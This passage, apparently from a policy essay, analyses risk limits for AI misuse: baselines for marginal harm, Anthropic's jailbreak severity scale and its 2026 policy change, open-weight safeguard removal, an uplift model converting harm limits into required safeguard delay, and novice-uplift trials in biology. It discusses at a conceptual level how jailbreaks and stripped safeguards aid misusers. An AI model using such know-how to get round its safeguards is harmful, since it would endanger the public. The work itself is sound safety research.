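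The table extends the British point in two ways. As deaths rise, the permitted frequency falls proportionally in the middle column and as steeply as the Dutch line in the right-hand column.

| Deaths in one event, at least | Permitted yearly frequency, falling in proportion | Permitted yearly frequency, falling with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
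| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

These limits are strict. The earlier limit of one expected death a year would allow an event that kills a thousand people to happen a hundred times as often as the middle column allows. The ten thousand novices and ten skilled actors in the earlier example cause such an event once every fifty years, which is 2,000 times as often as the middle column allows. The right-hand column also reflects the view that a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand separate deaths, which a limit on total expected deaths cannot reflect. Whether that view is right is a moral question, and regulators in different countries have answered it differently.

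A cost-benefit test compares the cost of a safeguard with the dollar value of the risk it removes. American agencies value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year, including the value that honest users lose, and lowers the yearly chance of an event that would kill 1,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents one expected death a year, worth about $10 million, so it fails the test. The ALARP principle might still require the developer to adopt it, since a cost of three times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

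The same safeguard is worth $100 million a year and passes easily if the true reduction is one in 100, but it is worth only $100,000 a year, which hardly anyone would pay for, if the reduction is one in 100,000. Specialists in biological weapons could believe either figure in good faith, and that disagreement matters much more than the choice between ALARP and a plain cost-benefit test.

### When someone intends the harm

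*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a direct statement of how much risk is too much. For example, a developer might promise that its model will add no more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The paper describes risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. It also describes regulators as the most legitimate actors to set limits on risk.

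Their caution about estimates is justified. If no event occurs in t years, statistics alone can show with 95% confidence only that the yearly rate is below about 3/t. Showing that a risk is below the British limit of one in 5,000 per year would therefore take 15,000 years without an event. Four years without an AI-assisted attack would not rule out a rate as high as three attacks every four years.

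Chemical plants don't have 15,000-year records either. Engineers estimate the risk of a rare accident by measuring how often valves, pumps and alarms fail and combining the rates. This works because valves fail from wear or bad welds, and thousands of similar valves have already failed. There is no comparable record of people who set out to cause an epidemic with a language model's help.

Failure rates are also harder to combine when someone is trying to cause the failure. If two alarms each fail one time in 100 for unrelated reasons, both fail one time in 10,000. Suppose two safeguards against misuse also each fail one time in 100. A person who gets past the first is probably more skilled or patient than average, and so more likely to get past the second. If that person's chance of getting past the second is one in two, both safeguards fail one time in 200. A developer who multiplied the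 two rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of 50.

Industrial risk limits usually apply to one site, which makes sense because the people near a plant face that plant's risk. But models from many developers may expose the same people to the same epidemic. Twenty companies that each stay within a limit of one in 5,000 could together produce a risk of one in 250. Someone has to decide whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them combined.

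The form of the British approach does carry over. It sets an outer limit on risk that no benefit normally justifies exceeding, and below that limit it requires continued improvement until the cost is out of proportion to the reduction in risk. A developer can meet this second requirement without a reliable estimate of the total risk, as long as it can compare safeguards with one another. The outer limit needs a number, which will be based on judgement rather than measurement for some time.

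Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on how the company met its own standard for Claude Opus 4, rejected a numerical target. It stated that the risk of AI helping people build such weapons cannot be quantified "in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". Instead, the company required itself to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It interpreted its policy as not requiring measures whose burden was disproportionate to their benefit. This resembles the ALARP principle, but it has no outer limit and the company judges what counts as disproportionate.

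Anthropic was right that an exact figure would have been false precision, but it could still have published a range. "Between one in 1,000 and one in a million a year" would be a poor basis for engineering, but the public could use it to see whether the company was accepting a risk that a chemical plant would never be allowed to impose.

### Four things to compare a model with

Even a perfect limit on added harm doesn't settle which baseline to use. Added harm is the difference between the harm with a model and the harm in the baseline, so a developer can change it by changing either one. The baseline could be a world without AI, the tools available in a fixed year, rivals' current models, or models that anyone can download.

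An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 10,000 novices each try to cause an event that would kill a thousand people, using the best help available in their situation. With the new model and its safeguards in place, each has a nine-in-a-million chance of success.

| Baseline | Novice's chance of success without the new model | Added by the new model | Expected added deaths a year |
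|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in a million | 8 in a million | 80 |
| Best tools of 2023 | 2 in a million | 7 in a million | 70 |
| Rivals' hosted models | 5 in a million | 4 in a million | 40 |
| Downloadable models | 8 in a million | 1 in a million | 10 |

With a harm limit of 20 deaths a year, the developer stays within the limit only if it compares its model with downloadable ones. In this example, downloadable models help misusers more than rivals' hosted models do, because safeguards on downloadable models are easier to remove. A downloadable model can therefore raise the baseline more than a well-protected model that is more capable.

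Comparison with no AI shows the total danger that language models have added. It comes closest to what the public would want to know, and both American laws lean towards it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is otherwise publicly available. California's statute limits this exclusion to information available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer can therefore claim the exclusion for information found in a textbook, but not for information found only through another company's chatbot.

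Fixed-year baselines, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, are close to this in practice. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report counts only the harm that highly capable AI adds beyond what attackers could do with the sorts of tools available in 2023. The policy it applied referred to "other available tools", which a reader could easily take to mean the tools available at the time. The difference between these two baselines had little effect in 2025, but it grows each year. Anthropic still uses the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

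Using a fixed year as the baseline makes results from successive models comparable. If a developer's figure rises from 20 expected deaths to 70, its models have become more dangerous, whatever competitors have done. But testers find it increasingly hard to recreate that year's conditions, because the web now contains a lot of text that newer models wrote, and volunteers who have used those models for years cannot unlearn what they picked up.

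A fixed-year baseline also can't show what one release would change. If ten equally helpful models are already on the market, an eleventh gets the same score as the first, although blocking it would prevent very little harm. To measure that change, the developer has to compare the model with whatever misusers could otherwise get today.

### The Log4Shell example

The draft scale that Anthropic published for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks uses such a moving baseline. It runs from CJS-0 (informational interest only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is several times more serious than the last. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools (capability gain), how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to weaponize and how easy it is to discover. They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise for special reasons but not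 lower.

A jailbreak that scores zero on the capability gain axis rates CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. This applies even if the jailbreak is public, works on every kind of target and takes no skill, because it gives attackers nothing they lacked.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its examples, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model to find the flaw that month. Anthropic assumes no other tool can find it yet, so the jailbreak is severe. In the other example, someone gets essentially the same behaviour from a model today. The jailbreak rates CJS-0 because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero.

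The verdict is sensible in this case. Organisations have had years to install corrected software, and their scanners warn them if they haven't. An attacker who learns of the flaw today gains very little, and potential victims are much safer than they were in 2021.

A baseline can also change without anyone becoming safer. Suppose a rival releases a model that can find a serious flaw unknown to defenders. A second model that finds the same flaw then gives attackers nothing new, so its score for capability gain could also fall to zero. Yet the flaw is still open, and more people can now find it. On the scale, this case is rated like Log4Shell unless the rater uses discretion to raise the level, which Anthropic allows when a rubric underestimates the real risk.

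The same comparison affects what Anthropic's classifiers block. They are meant to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but they treat searches for those that other models can find as low-risk. So a request can move from the blocked group to the mostly permitted one because a competitor has released a better model. Anthropic allows this because defenders use the same searches to repair their systems, and it believes they gain more than attackers do when knowledge of flaws spreads.

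That reason depends on being able to fix the flaw. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, and its customers can install the fix soon after. Nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities that way. If several models offered novices useful help with a biological weapon, the public would be no better protected than when only one did. A moving baseline is therefore more defensible in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic roughly follows this distinction by using a fixed year as the baseline for novel weapons and currently available tools as the baseline for cyber jailbreaks.

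### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and change the model. The developer can't monitor its use, ban accounts or recall downloaded copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible for this reason. A downloadable model permanently raises the baseline for judging added harm, while a company can withdraw a hosted model or protect it better.

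In 2026, RAND researchers tested several open-weight models for biological risk. Steph Guerra, the molecular biologist who leads this work, said in an interview with RAND that the models were quite comparable in capability to leading models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She concluded that many capable actors could obtain such a model and remove the safeguards that make it refuse.

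Other evidence suggests the gap is small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's open-weight models did about as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models generally lag closed ones by only several months.

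American and British government evaluators tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses. After the evaluators gave it initial access, the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot later released the weights, so a cybersecurity baseline now has to include tools of this kind, although one success in ten under favourable conditions doesn't show that a beginner could attack a real company.

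These findings measure what models can do and how easily people can remove their safeguards, not how much a novice's chance of causing an epidemic has risen. Guerra stressed that information is one small step, since an attacker would also have to obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent. She said researchers find it very hard to test the whole process, so they rely on snapshots of parts of it. She also told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

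"Many capable actors" may also exclude the people whom safeguards on hosted models are best at stopping. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Someone who cannot set up a large model on rented computers gets no help from being able to download it. That obstacle may not last, because a skilled person can alter a model once and share the result. Developers who use downloadable models as their baseline should therefore check every few months what novices can actually get running.

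Developers of downloadable models have mostly not supplied the measurements that this would require. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed tests that account for how people can modify such models. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one followed all four practices they checked, while most followed none. A developer of a closed model that claims its model adds little to what people can download is therefore often comparing it with models that nobody has tested properly.

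If downloadable models already give misusers substantial help, stronger safeguards on hosted models will prevent less harm, and other defences will matter more. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) proposes nine, including wider screening of orders for biological materials, early warning of attacks and rapid response to outbreaks. Some would obstruct a misuser whichever model they used. RAND expects restrictions on materials and information to work best against a lone individual with few resources, while a state programme may respond only to a higher cost or a greater chance of exposure.

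### "Others offer it anyway"

A developer whose rivals provide equally dangerous help can argue that strict safeguards on its own model would only send misusers elsewhere and deny honest users useful answers. This argument can be correct about the effect of one company's decision.

This rule fails when every company follows it. Suppose two companies offer equally helpful models, and without either of them a novice would have only the tools of 2023. With the numbers above, either model raises his chance of success from two in a million to nine in a million. If one company withdraws its model, he uses the other's and his chance stays at nine in a million. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its model adds no expected deaths, even though the two models together add 70 a year.

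The same thing can happen step by step. Suppose eight companies release models one after another, and each model raises the novice's chance by one in a million above the best help then available. Each release adds ten expected deaths a year, which is within its company's limit of 20, but together they add 80.

Using a fixed year for everyone prevents this. Both companies in the first example would report 70 added deaths, and both would fail. This counts the same deaths twice, but it errs on the side of caution. Another solution is to set one limit for the whole industry and divide both the limit and the added deaths among the companies. Each of the two would then be responsible for 35 deaths. If only the deaths were divided, ten companies with seven each would all pass a limit of 20, even though the total was still 70.

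A government could impose such an arrangement, and companies could agree on one if each could check that the others were complying, but no company can impose it on its competitors. Until such an arrangement exists, a developer that observes a shared limit alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, with little or no reduction in total harm. This explains why the argument persuades people who would never accept it as a general principle.

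Even for a single company, the argument holds only if the alternative is available to the same people, helps them equally well, and will remain available. A rival's hosted model may not meet the last condition. The rival could improve its safeguards next month, leaving the company that had copied its low standard with the weaker safeguards. It is more reasonable to count a downloadable model in the baseline, because nobody can withdraw copies that people already have.

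Future downloadable models are different because companies and governments can still decide whether to release or permit them. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They accepted that such models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Whether or not they are right, a company that helps raise the baseline further can't treat that rise as outside its control when it assesses its own models.

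### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, did not take competitors into account in this way. Anthropic now describes its earlier commitment as one to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". In February 2026, it replaced that commitment with one list of what it plans to do whatever other developers do, and another of what it recommends the whole industry do to keep catastrophic risk low. It does not promise to follow the industry list if other developers don't.

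Its main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added reasons drawn from experience. Capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Without clear evidence, the company found it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and American policy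 had shifted towards competitiveness. One company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards Anthropic expected future models to need. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that the highest security level for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

The last reason has little bearing on unsophisticated misuse. Anthropic reports that the protections it introduced in 2025, chiefly against people with modest resources and expertise, proved feasible at reasonable cost. It still commits in its policy to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. It also expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the industry for that threshold, although it gives no guarantee against attackers who continually adapt. The problem of ambiguous tests does apply to unsophisticated misuse, because the tests could not settle whether a model helps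 novices.

The new policy puts conditions on what it calls "marginal risk analysis", the argument that the company's own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies partly on this argument when the absolute risk from the industry is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the risk report. Ordinarily the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

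Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It admits it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

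Press coverage focused on what the company had given up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead, and Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The loss is considerable because a promise to stop matters most when competitors are close behind and stopping is expensive, and in that situation the new policy leaves the decision to the company's judgement.

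The argument depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". Anthropic cannot avoid the risk a competitor creates, but the competitor can, and the competitor could likewise call Anthropic's risk unavoidable. If every leading developer adopted the policy word for word, each could publish an honest comparison, get its board's approval and go ahead, while the total risk rose as in the example of the eight releases.

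In Anthropic's defence, it might not have kept the old promise in such a situation either, and the public would have learned less if it had quietly reinterpreted that promise. The new policy requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if it believes its contribution is small. Regulators and competitors could use these acknowledgements as evidence to set a common limit. The policy does not quantify the risk Anthropic would accept in the meantime.

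## From a limit on harm to a required strength of safeguards

A developer that has chosen a harm limit and a baseline still doesn't know how good its safeguards must be, because the limit is in deaths or dollars a year, while a red team reports how long it took to get harmful requests answered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with Clymer and colleagues on their safety case to connect these measurements. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim was to determine what developers should measure about a safeguard and what results are good enough for a given level of risk.

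An uplift model is one way to calculate how strong safeguards must be to keep harm below a set limit. It treats safeguards as a delay. Novices who spend weeks evading them have fewer weeks left for the project itself, so they are less likely to succeed before giving up. To use the model, a developer needs to know how long the delay is, how long novices keep trying, and how their chance of success grows with time.

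### Measuring the delay

The hypothetical developer in the safety case estimates the delay from curves that plot how much help the red team obtained against the time it spent. These curves are useful only if the red team tries as hard as a determined misuser would. The developer therefore pays its contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting requests answered, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and avoids hiring anyone with shares in the company, who might prefer the safeguards to pass. The people who build the safeguards don't see the test requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them.

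Some of the rules make the test easier than real misuse. Red team members may take the requests in any order, whereas a novice needs answers in the order his project requires them. They can also submit an answer for grading every few minutes and learn the score immediately, while a novice who acts on a wrong answer may lose weeks. Both rules tend to make the measured delay too short, which is safer than making it too long.

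The test has to reproduce the effect of daily repairs to the safeguards. A red team member who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests in one afternoon, before the next repair. The experts in the safety case judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, because the rest of his project takes up his time, so a daily repair would stop him after three. The developer therefore updates its safeguards during the test after every three answered requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

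### The equations

The calculation has seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Expert estimate |
| D | Expected damage from one success | Expert estimate |
| f(t) | How common it is for an attempt to last a time t | Expert estimate |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Expert estimate |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unprotected model | Expert estimate, using tests of the model's abilities |
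| Q | Requests a novice makes per day or week with the unprotected model | Expert estimate, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red team |

The added harm, U, is the yearly harm with the protected model minus the yearly harm with no AI:

U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integrals average the chance of success over all the lengths of time people persist. As before, the safeguards are strong enough if the added harm stays below T.

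Nobody estimates p_post, the chance of success with the protected model, directly. It comes from a fourth equation, which must hold for every number of requests r:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes three requests a day. With an unprotected model, he completes 84 requests in four weeks. If evading a protected model's safeguards for those requests takes another eight weeks, his chance of success after twelve weeks with that model equals his chance after four weeks with the unprotected one.

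The paper's equation for R_none appears to misprint p_none as p_pre. As printed, the risk in a world without AI would equal the risk with an unprotected model. Since safeguards can only delay a novice, U could then never rise above zero, and every model would pass whatever the limit was. Clymer and colleagues almost certainly meant p_none, because they define it as the chance of success with no AI assistant but never use it in their equations.

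### A worked example

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year. Five last four weeks, four last twelve weeks and one lasts forty weeks. Evading the safeguards takes eight weeks, all at the start. These numbers are invented.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success with no AI | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
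| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 40 weeks | 1 | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.014 | 0.155 | 0.060 |

The last column follows from the eight-week delay. Novices who give up after four weeks never get past the safeguards. Those who persist for twelve weeks get four weeks of useful help, so their chance is 0.5%, the same as after four weeks with the unprotected model. The novice who persists for forty weeks gets thirty-two weeks of help, for which the example assumes a 4% chance.

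The unprotected model would add 0.141 successes a year to the 0.014 expected without AI. With safeguards, it would add 0.046, about a third as many. If each success killed a thousand people, the safeguarded model would add 46 expected deaths a year. A developer with a harm limit of 50 could release it, but one with the limit of 20 used earlier could not, even with the same safeguards and the same evidence about them.

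Most of the remaining risk comes from the one attempt in ten made by novices who persist for forty weeks. They account for 0.030 of the 0.046 added successes, or about 65%. An eight-week delay removes all the risk from people who would have given up within a month and three-quarters of the risk from those who persist for twelve weeks, but it lowers the forty-week novices' chance of success only from 5% to 4%. A red team that fails to get through in two weeks has shown that impatient novices will fail, but most of the risk in this example comes from patient ones.

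How the delay builds up also matters. Suppose that each week of useful help requires two more weeks of evasion, because the developer keeps repairing its safeguards and the novice has to start again. The twelve-week novices still get four weeks of help. The forty-week novice now gets only about thirteen, and linear interpolation between the example's figures puts his chance of success at 2.1% instead of 4%. The added successes fall from 0.046 to about 0.036 a year, even though novices who give up after four weeks now get a little help. Frequent repair therefore protects better than a single hard obstacle against patient novices, but less well against casual attempts.

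Using an average delay can also understate the risk. Suppose half the novices need sixteen weeks to get past the safeguards, and the other half need no time because they have bought a jailbreak or know someone who has one. The average is still eight weeks, but the model now adds about 82 expected deaths a year instead of 46. Clymer and colleagues account for this variation by treating E(r) as a random quantity, but a developer that uses only its average does not.

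### From the limit to the delay

A developer can also start from T and solve for the delay. The next table shows this calculation for the same ten attempts, using linear interpolation between the example's figures and placing the whole delay at the start.

| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Added successes a year | Added deaths a year, at 1,000 per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 141 |
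| 8 weeks | 0.046 | 46 |
| 18 weeks | 0.020 | 20 |
| 28 weeks | 0.010 | 10 |
| 33 weeks | 0.0006 | Less than 1 |

A limit of 20 deaths a year requires safeguards that delay a novice by eighteen weeks, and a limit of one death a year requires a delay of about thirty-three weeks. Converting the harm limit into a required delay gives engineers a target they can work to.

The longer delays in the table depend on a correction to the equations. Uncorrected, the equations imply that a protected model could make the world safer than no model at all. With a delay of thirty-six weeks, the forty-week novice would have only four weeks of help and a 0.5% chance of success, half what he would have with no AI. Someone might waste most of a year this way, but he could also give up on the model and carry on without it, so the table uses the figure for no AI as the minimum.

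The required delay depends heavily on how many attempts novices make each year. If the limit is 20 deaths a year, one attempt a year would require no safeguards, because even the unprotected model would add only 14 deaths. Ten attempts would require a delay of eighteen weeks, twenty would require twenty-eight weeks, and a hundred just over thirty-two. Two experts who disagree about whether novices make one attempt a year or ten therefore also disagree about whether the model needs safeguards, and red-teaming cannot resolve their disagreement.

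The required strength of safeguards is just as sensitive to defences outside the model. Clymer and colleagues point out that measures such as hardening critical infrastructure reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the damage if it does, without making safeguards harder to evade. In the example, if better preparation for outbreaks halved the deaths from each successful attempt, the delay needed to meet the limit of 20 would fall from eighteen weeks to nine. A government could therefore halve the delay required of developers by making those preparations, or double it again by letting them lapse.

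### When the safeguards suddenly fail

All this assumes the safeguards stay as strong as they were when the red team tested them. To find out how quickly a developer must act if the safeguards weaken, Clymer and colleagues simulate the release of a universal jailbreak. Attempts begin at random times. Until the jailbreak appears, each novice progresses at the slow rate the safeguards allow. After that, the novice continues from the same point at the speed of someone with an unprotected model. The researchers run the simulation many times and average the yearly rate of harm.

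In their example, the risk starts low, because nobody has had time to finish an attempt, and levels off some months after release. When the jailbreak appears, the risk climbs again towards a higher level and passes the harm limit three months later. The developer allows itself one month to correct a deployment, so it has about two months to notice the problem.

The three-month figure is illustrative, as are the attempt numbers, damage and success curves behind it, and readers can enter their own values in the paper's interactive version. The lag depends heavily on how far below its limit the developer starts. In the worked example, a permanent universal jailbreak would raise the added deaths from 46 a year towards 141. A developer with a limit of 50 would have very little time before passing it, one with a limit of 100 would have longer, and one with a limit of 150 would never reach it. A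 developer that uses the calculation to choose the weakest safeguards that meet its limit therefore leaves itself almost no time for repairs.

The paper's pseudocode for the simulation appears to double-count the progress a novice makes before the jailbreak. If the program that produced the graph does the same, the graph overstates the risk after the jailbreak, and the true lag is somewhat longer than three months.

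A more serious weakness is the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when. News of a working jailbreak could easily attract people who had thought the project hopeless. If the news tripled attempts in the worked example, the added deaths would rise towards 451 a year instead of 141 and pass any given limit sooner.

The simulation also covers only harms that take a novice weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues leave faster harms as an open question, and say their kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm. Some cyberattacks probably fall into this group, because an attacker using the model can do all the work on a computer, without obtaining materials or learning laboratory skills.

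### What the calculation assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They acknowledge that some are false, but they believe a developer can compensate by choosing cautious numbers. This works better for some assumptions than for others.

The calculation takes the number of attempts as fixed and spreads them evenly over the year. It uses the same number, a, with and without the model, so it leaves out anyone who tries only because the model exists. If half of the ten attempts in the worked example happened only because the model existed, the baseline would be 0.007 successes a year instead of 0.014, and the model would add 53 deaths instead of 46. The correction is small in this example because so few people succeed without AI. It would be larger if the model attracted many more people, and a cautious developer can allow for that by raising a in the case with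 the model. Safeguards may also reduce the number of attempts, since some people will give up after their first few refusals, but the calculation doesn't account for this.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. The expected number of successes is the same even if successes tend to cluster, because averages add up the same way whether or not events are linked. But it can change a great deal if novices share what they learn. A published jailbreak moves the added harm towards the figure for the unprotected model until the developer fixes the flaw, and a red team whose members work separately will miss this effect. The developer in the safety case buys jailbreaks on black markets, which only partly makes up for this omission.

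The assumption that time is the only thing a model changes is the hardest to defend. An assistant might lead a novice to attempt something more ambitious, but the calculation uses the same D in both worlds. If the people who used the protected model in the worked example caused twice as many deaths per success, the model would add 106 deaths a year instead of 46. A developer could include this extra harm in D, but someone would first have to estimate how much more ambitious novices become, which red teams don't measure and a trial could hardly test. An assistant might also save a novice money or help him avoid attention. An account ban, however, can do more than waste his time, because the developer may report him to the police.

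The calculation also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected model, at a fixed daily rate, with no benefit from extra answers. But someone who has to work for each answer will presumably use a search engine where he can and save his effort for the questions he can't answer elsewhere. He then needs far fewer evasions than the test assumes. The daily rate may not stay fixed either, since someone whose jailbreak works for a single day has good reason to ask as much as he can and save the answers. The paper's remedy is to set the daily rate at an upper bound for the whole project. Three useful answers a day may have been a fair upper bound for a chatbot in early 2025, but it looks low for a system that can work through a long task by itself.

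Finally, the calculation counts only attempts of two weeks or more, assuming that nobody succeeds in less. This assumption is safe while even a well-advised beginner needs months. It weakens as models improve, because a model that shortened the work to less than two weeks would lead to successes that the calculation leaves out. A developer would therefore have to check the assumption again for each new model.

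### What experiments show about the inputs

Experiments can help estimate the two success curves, p_none and p_pre. The best evidence so far comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. One of the trial's researchers explains why it was needed in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. By early 2025, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work.

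Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models of summer 2025 with safety classifiers switched off, and gave the other 76 internet access alone. The participants worked without human guidance over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus. Three of the tasks were the core of the process.

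Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In growing cells, the task where models seemed to help most, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

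This result is compatible with either no uplift or substantial uplift. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. As a rough check, suppose an unprotected model multiplied every chance of success without AI in the worked example by 1.4. It would add about six deaths a year and meet a limit of 20 without safeguards. At the top of the interval, 2.62, it would add about 23 and exceed the limit. The best available trial therefore can't establish whether the model would need safeguards even in this rough check. The multiplier is also for single tasks, whereas the calculation needs the chance of completing a whole project. If three independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely, completing all three would become 2.7 times as likely. However, Hong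 and colleagues estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for their three core tasks together, again with a wide interval.

Novices gained much more on written questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to thirteen hours for hard problems in virology and other areas of biology that matter for biosecurity. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28%, while experts with only the internet scored 22%. The groups were small. Ten people answered most of the written questions, and 47 did the programming tasks.

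In that study, nearly 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, which suggests that evading the safeguards on those products involved almost no delay. But the participants were answering test questions, and some had tested language models before, so their experience may not match that of a beginner asking openly for help with a weapon.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) argues that novices in the laboratory trial may have struggled partly because models gave them bad advice. This is less reassuring than the explanation suggested by the contrast between the two studies, that models supplied knowledge which novices then struggled to use at the bench. The paper re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis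 had counted 56 people in the group with models as getting this step right, but only 29 of them had used a workable plan in their last attempt. The other 27 had often gone wrong because a model advised them badly. Twelve of the 29 (41%) then succeeded in the hands-on part, whereas the success rate would be 21% if all 56 were counted as having started from a workable plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues can't show that participants with bad plans would have done as well as the others if their plans had been good. But they report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better. The trial's p_pre is therefore probably too low for current models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that the latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61% on the virology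 test, about twice what novices scored with help from 2025 models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

A larger study led by Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), did test a newer model, but participants only wrote plans. It recruited 527 people for exercises on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. For biology, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Some wrote plans with an unreleased model, some used a search engine, and others drafted a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which were which. The researchers counted uplift as material only if, for both new and revised plans, the model raised a score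 by at least a tenth of its range and by more than chance would explain.

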